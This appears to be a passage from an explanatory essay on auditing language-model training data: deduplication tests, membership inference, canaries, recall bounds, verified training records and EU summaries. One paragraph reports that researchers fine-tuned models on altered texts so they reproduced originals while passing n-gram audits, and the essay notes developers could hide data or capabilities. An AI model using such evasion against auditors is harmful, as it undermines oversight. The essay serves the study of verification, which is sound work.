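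Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how well such definitions work. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document. They collected the 151,598 passages in which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They deleted all exact copies of these 50-token passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of those passages word for word.

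A much stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The share of passages that a retrained model could complete fell to about 1 percent, but the filter removed about 31 percent of the training text. Requiring ten shared tokens removed less than 2 percent of the text, but a retrained model could then complete more of the passages.

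For every leftover passage the researchers looked up, they found near-copies that the filter had missed, so the retrained models were not inventing long passages. Some of the passages were boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's paragraph in which only the surname changes. After the strictest filter, more of the leftover passages were patterns almost anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. Cohen's clean-room world would exclude the near-copies too.

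Liu and colleagues also deliberately got around the definition. They fine-tuned models on altered copies of a news article and other harmless texts, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. Several models then reproduced the original word for word. A dishonest developer could use this method to pass an *n*-gram audit.

If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage verbatim, that is good evidence that its training data contained something very close to the passage, but not proof that it contained the exact text. Failure to complete a passage is much weaker evidence that the passage was absent. The test detects only what the model has memorised well enough to recite, and most documents affect the model less strongly than that.

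### Looking for a fainter trace

Membership inference tries to detect that trace. In its simplest form, someone measures how well a model predicts a text and, if the prediction is unusually good, concludes that the text was in the training data. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them.

Many early successes came from flawed tests. A popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as texts the models had seen and articles from after 2023 as texts they hadn't, so a program could pass by recognising which period an article came from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, recount that one program picked out 94.7 percent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the newer ones, looking only at which words each article contained and without consulting any model.

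Wang and colleagues built a fairer test using models whose developers had published the order of the training data. They took a copy of each model from partway through training and compared documents it had already processed with documents it had not yet processed. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups should not differ in any other way. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published methods distinguished the two groups significantly better than guessing would.

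Stronger methods use reference models to measure how predictable a text is to a model that hasn't trained on it. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters each. Their best score under ordinary training conditions was 0.699, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In a small model, training on each document twice instead of once raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

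Outsiders usually can't train reference models for a commercial system, and may see only its answers. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used only a model's answers. They gave the model the start of a document, collected many continuations and measured how much these overlapped with the real one. The method worked less well on GPT-4o than on older OpenAI models, which the researchers took as a sign of better privacy protection. But several of their tests separated texts by date, a weakness they acknowledge, and a model that resists the method may still have trained on the text.

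### The missing comparison

If a method flags a document as part of a model's training data, we need the false-positive rate to judge that evidence. This is how often the method would flag the document if the model had trained without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot estimate this rate for a large commercial model, because they don't know what else was in the training data and could not afford to retrain the model without the document.

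Testing the method on other documents that the model can't have seen does not establish the false-positive rate for the document in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine an unusual document that models predict perfectly half the time without having trained on it, because of chance in training. In their example, models never predict any other unseen document well. The true false-positive rate for the unusual document is 50 percent, but a check on the other documents would put it at zero.

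A test can avoid this problem if the owner of a text adds something random before the developer collects it. For example, a news site could put a random nine-digit number, one of a billion possibilities, in each article. If the model later assigns the real number a higher probability than all but 999 of the others, the chance of this happening by luck is one in a million. The calculation doesn't require a second model. But the test can only show that a developer used the article, not that the developer left it out, and it can't be applied to text that was collected without such a number.

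*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) did have the missing comparison. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, training order and intermediate weights of its OLMo 2 models. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter version, replacing 0.135 percent of the text with their own documents. They had arranged these in 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They could compare the result with the institute's own model, which had trained on almost the same text without the inserted documents.

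When the model saw a new document once, training made that document more predictable relative to its partner in 85 percent of pairs. The average effect was clear, but it was seldom enough to identify a particular document. The researchers' main test, set to flag 1 percent of the documents left out of training, caught only 3.8 percent of those included. An improved version caught 8.8 percent, or 31.4 percent with a separate threshold for each type of document. If only one candidate document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 percent of the main test's flags would be false alarms.

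Collections of documents were much easier to test than single documents, which Banaei and colleagues say cannot be decided. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the inserted documents had been in the training data, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the published weights from before this stage instead of the twin.

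This is encouraging for anyone auditing a hazard filter, since a hazardous literature contains many documents. But unseen documents also became more predictable if they resembled the inserted ones. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the predictability of similar papers that neither model had seen rose by nearly twice as much as inclusion itself added. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as part of the data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. A model trained on plenty of permitted biology might also appear to have been trained on the excluded papers.

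A developer who wants to prove absence, unlike an accuser, mainly needs to know how often the test would miss documents that were there. Measuring that takes a second model that did train on them. *Deep Ignorance* had such a model, but a company would have to pay for one. Traces of a document also fade as training continues. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most about a fifth of their measured peak effect by the end. Later fine-tuning weakened the traces less, leaving 89 percent of the average effect. Repetition made detection easier, and the main test caught 79 percent of papers the model had seen eight times, although that figure rests on only about 100 pairs. A test that finds nothing is therefore better evidence against the presence of widely copied material than of a paper that appeared only once.

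### What a score of zero rules out

Testers can also question the model directly instead of examining its training data. The conversational version of talkie-1930 got none of 1,025 later events right under the strict scoring used by Luo and colleagues, but it might have answered other questions about later events correctly.

If the model can answer a share *p* of all questions of this kind, and the testers drew their 1,025 questions independently and at random, the probability that it gets none right is (1 − *p*)¹⁰²⁵. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.29 percent, which is therefore the upper limit on *p* at 95 percent confidence. When no answers are correct, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a good approximation of this limit.

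That limit applies to what the model can recall, which may be much less than it was taught. It correctly answered only 34.5 percent of questions about events before its cutoff. If it recalls 34.5 percent of what it was taught, and recalls leaked and permitted facts equally well, the limit on the share of later events it was taught rises to 0.29 ÷ 0.345, or about 0.85 percent.

Equal recall is a generous assumption, because a famous event from before 1931 may appear in thousands of the model's books, while a leaked event may appear in only one misdated volume. If the model recalled only 5 percent of what had leaked, the limit would be 5.8 percent. Leaks also tend to occur in groups, since one leaked yearbook can cover hundreds of events. The 1,025 questions are then not independent, so they provide less information than the independent questions on which the formula is based.

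The limit also depends on the scoring. Under relaxed scoring, which didn't require the right year, the model gave about nine correct answers on later events, so the upper limit on recall is about 1.5 percent. Dividing that by its relaxed score on earlier events, 53.3 percent, gives a limit of nearly 3 percent on the share of later events it was taught. This limit is probably too high, because some of the nine answers may have been lucky guesses.

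These limits do not apply to other kinds of question. The selection favoured famous events because a modern model had to know them. Luo and colleagues point out that the test would not detect social attitudes from after the cutoff. It would also count a correct answer about an event before the cutoff as legitimate, even if the model had learned it from a modern history book.

For a hazardous subject, a low average could mislead even if it were exact. A model that knows 0.3 percent of the relevant facts might know nothing useful, or it might know the one step that most people get wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 questions with no correct answers. Testers would do better to focus on the steps that experts consider decisive, although they could not then treat the questions as a random sample.

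### Records that someone else can check

Questioning a model may also fail to reveal a capability that its developer has hidden. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives this as one reason to verify the training data instead. A developer can begin by freezing the training files and publishing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from their contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the developer can't secretly delete a document later. But the hash does not show that the developer trained the model on those files, or only on those files.

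Choi and colleagues proposed a way to link a model to its training documents. The developer calculates a starting number from the hashes of all the documents, and this number determines the model's initial random weights and the order of the documents. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights. The auditor later receives the documents, the code and the saved copies. If the developer substitutes a different set of documents, their hashes will give a different starting number and therefore a different order, which will not match the saved weights.

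The auditor can check the match because a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. Each saved copy should do best on the documents used just before it was saved. Checking 1 percent of the documents takes about 1.3 percent of the computation used for training. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the auditor can rerun it from one saved copy to the next and compare the resulting weights with those of the later copy.

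The researchers tried this on a model with 124 million parameters, simulating a developer who secretly adds text to the training data. The prediction test didn't help, because the auditor doesn't know which extra documents to try. But the weights changed by a suspicious amount during the stretch of training that included the added text, and repeating the training exposed the difference, even when the added text was only 5 percent of that stretch and came from a different source.

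Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of text hidden in a few stretches of training. Suppose an auditor divides training into 1,000 stretches and repeats ten random ones. If half of the stretches contain hidden text, the auditor will almost certainly repeat at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 1 percent. The method is therefore good at exposing a developer who lies about much of the data, but a hazardous subject may take up very little of it. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody can list that data in advance.

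The auditor also has to see confidential data and weights. An earlier proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), would run the checks on trusted computers with no outside connection, so that the auditor holds only hashes. Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In ZkAudit, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer commits to a dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on them. An auditor might ask how many documents contain at least two terms from a hazard word list.

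*ZKPROV* (2025) offers a proof that a developer trained or fine-tuned a model on a particular approved dataset, without disclosing the dataset's contents. To show that a model never learned something, a proof also has to rule out training on other data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method intended to prove that a developer did not use specified data. It checks a random sample of the training process, because full cryptographic proofs of training take a lot of computation and many work only for tiny models. This comes closest to what a developer of a filtered model would need, but somebody still has to specify the data, and a paraphrase that nobody thought to include could remain in the training set.

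Verified training data can still contain hazardous material. An honest developer whose filter missed 10,000 hazardous documents could pass all these checks, because the documents would be in the declared data. Somebody has to search the data itself, since the developer's description of it may be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the open training text of an OLMo 2 model for passages from the US central bank's policy statements and minutes. The latest they found dated from 2 November 2022, about a year before the cutoff given in the model's documentation. The model had apparently been trained on less than its documentation implied, which is harmless for a filter, but documentation could as easily understate what the training data contains.

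### Public summaries and private logs

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied most of their scraped text, generally the top 10 percent of domains by volume. They describe licensed, user-supplied and AI-generated data in more general terms, along with their measures for removing illegal content.

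The summary does not list individual documents, so a reader could learn that a developer had scraped a large archive of scientific papers, but not whether it had then removed the dangerous ones. Hazardous science is often legal, so the description of how the developer removed illegal content may not cover it. The template also doesn't include a hazard filter's recall. A website missing from the list may have been too small to qualify, or its text may have been collected from a copy elsewhere.

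Full training records would be better evidence than this summary. In some ways they would also be better than a clean room's log, which leaves out what the engineers read in earlier jobs. For a model trained from random weights, a complete record covers everything it has learned from. An auditor can also repeat part of the training, which isn't possible with conversations between engineers.

The record of training data has to be complete, including the data behind any borrowed weights, the fine-tuning examples, and any text that other models wrote or transcribed. This is harder to check than a clean room's specification, which a lawyer can read in full. An auditor facing 400 million documents has to rely on search software, which may miss the same things the original filter missed.

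An opponent may also test a clean room's log by demanding documents and questioning the people who wrote it. Few developers have opened their training records to similar scrutiny. Under *Kastigar*, prosecutors cannot use their evidence unless they prove that it came from an independent source. A developer can satisfy the EU's rule by describing where its data came from, without proving that anything was absent.
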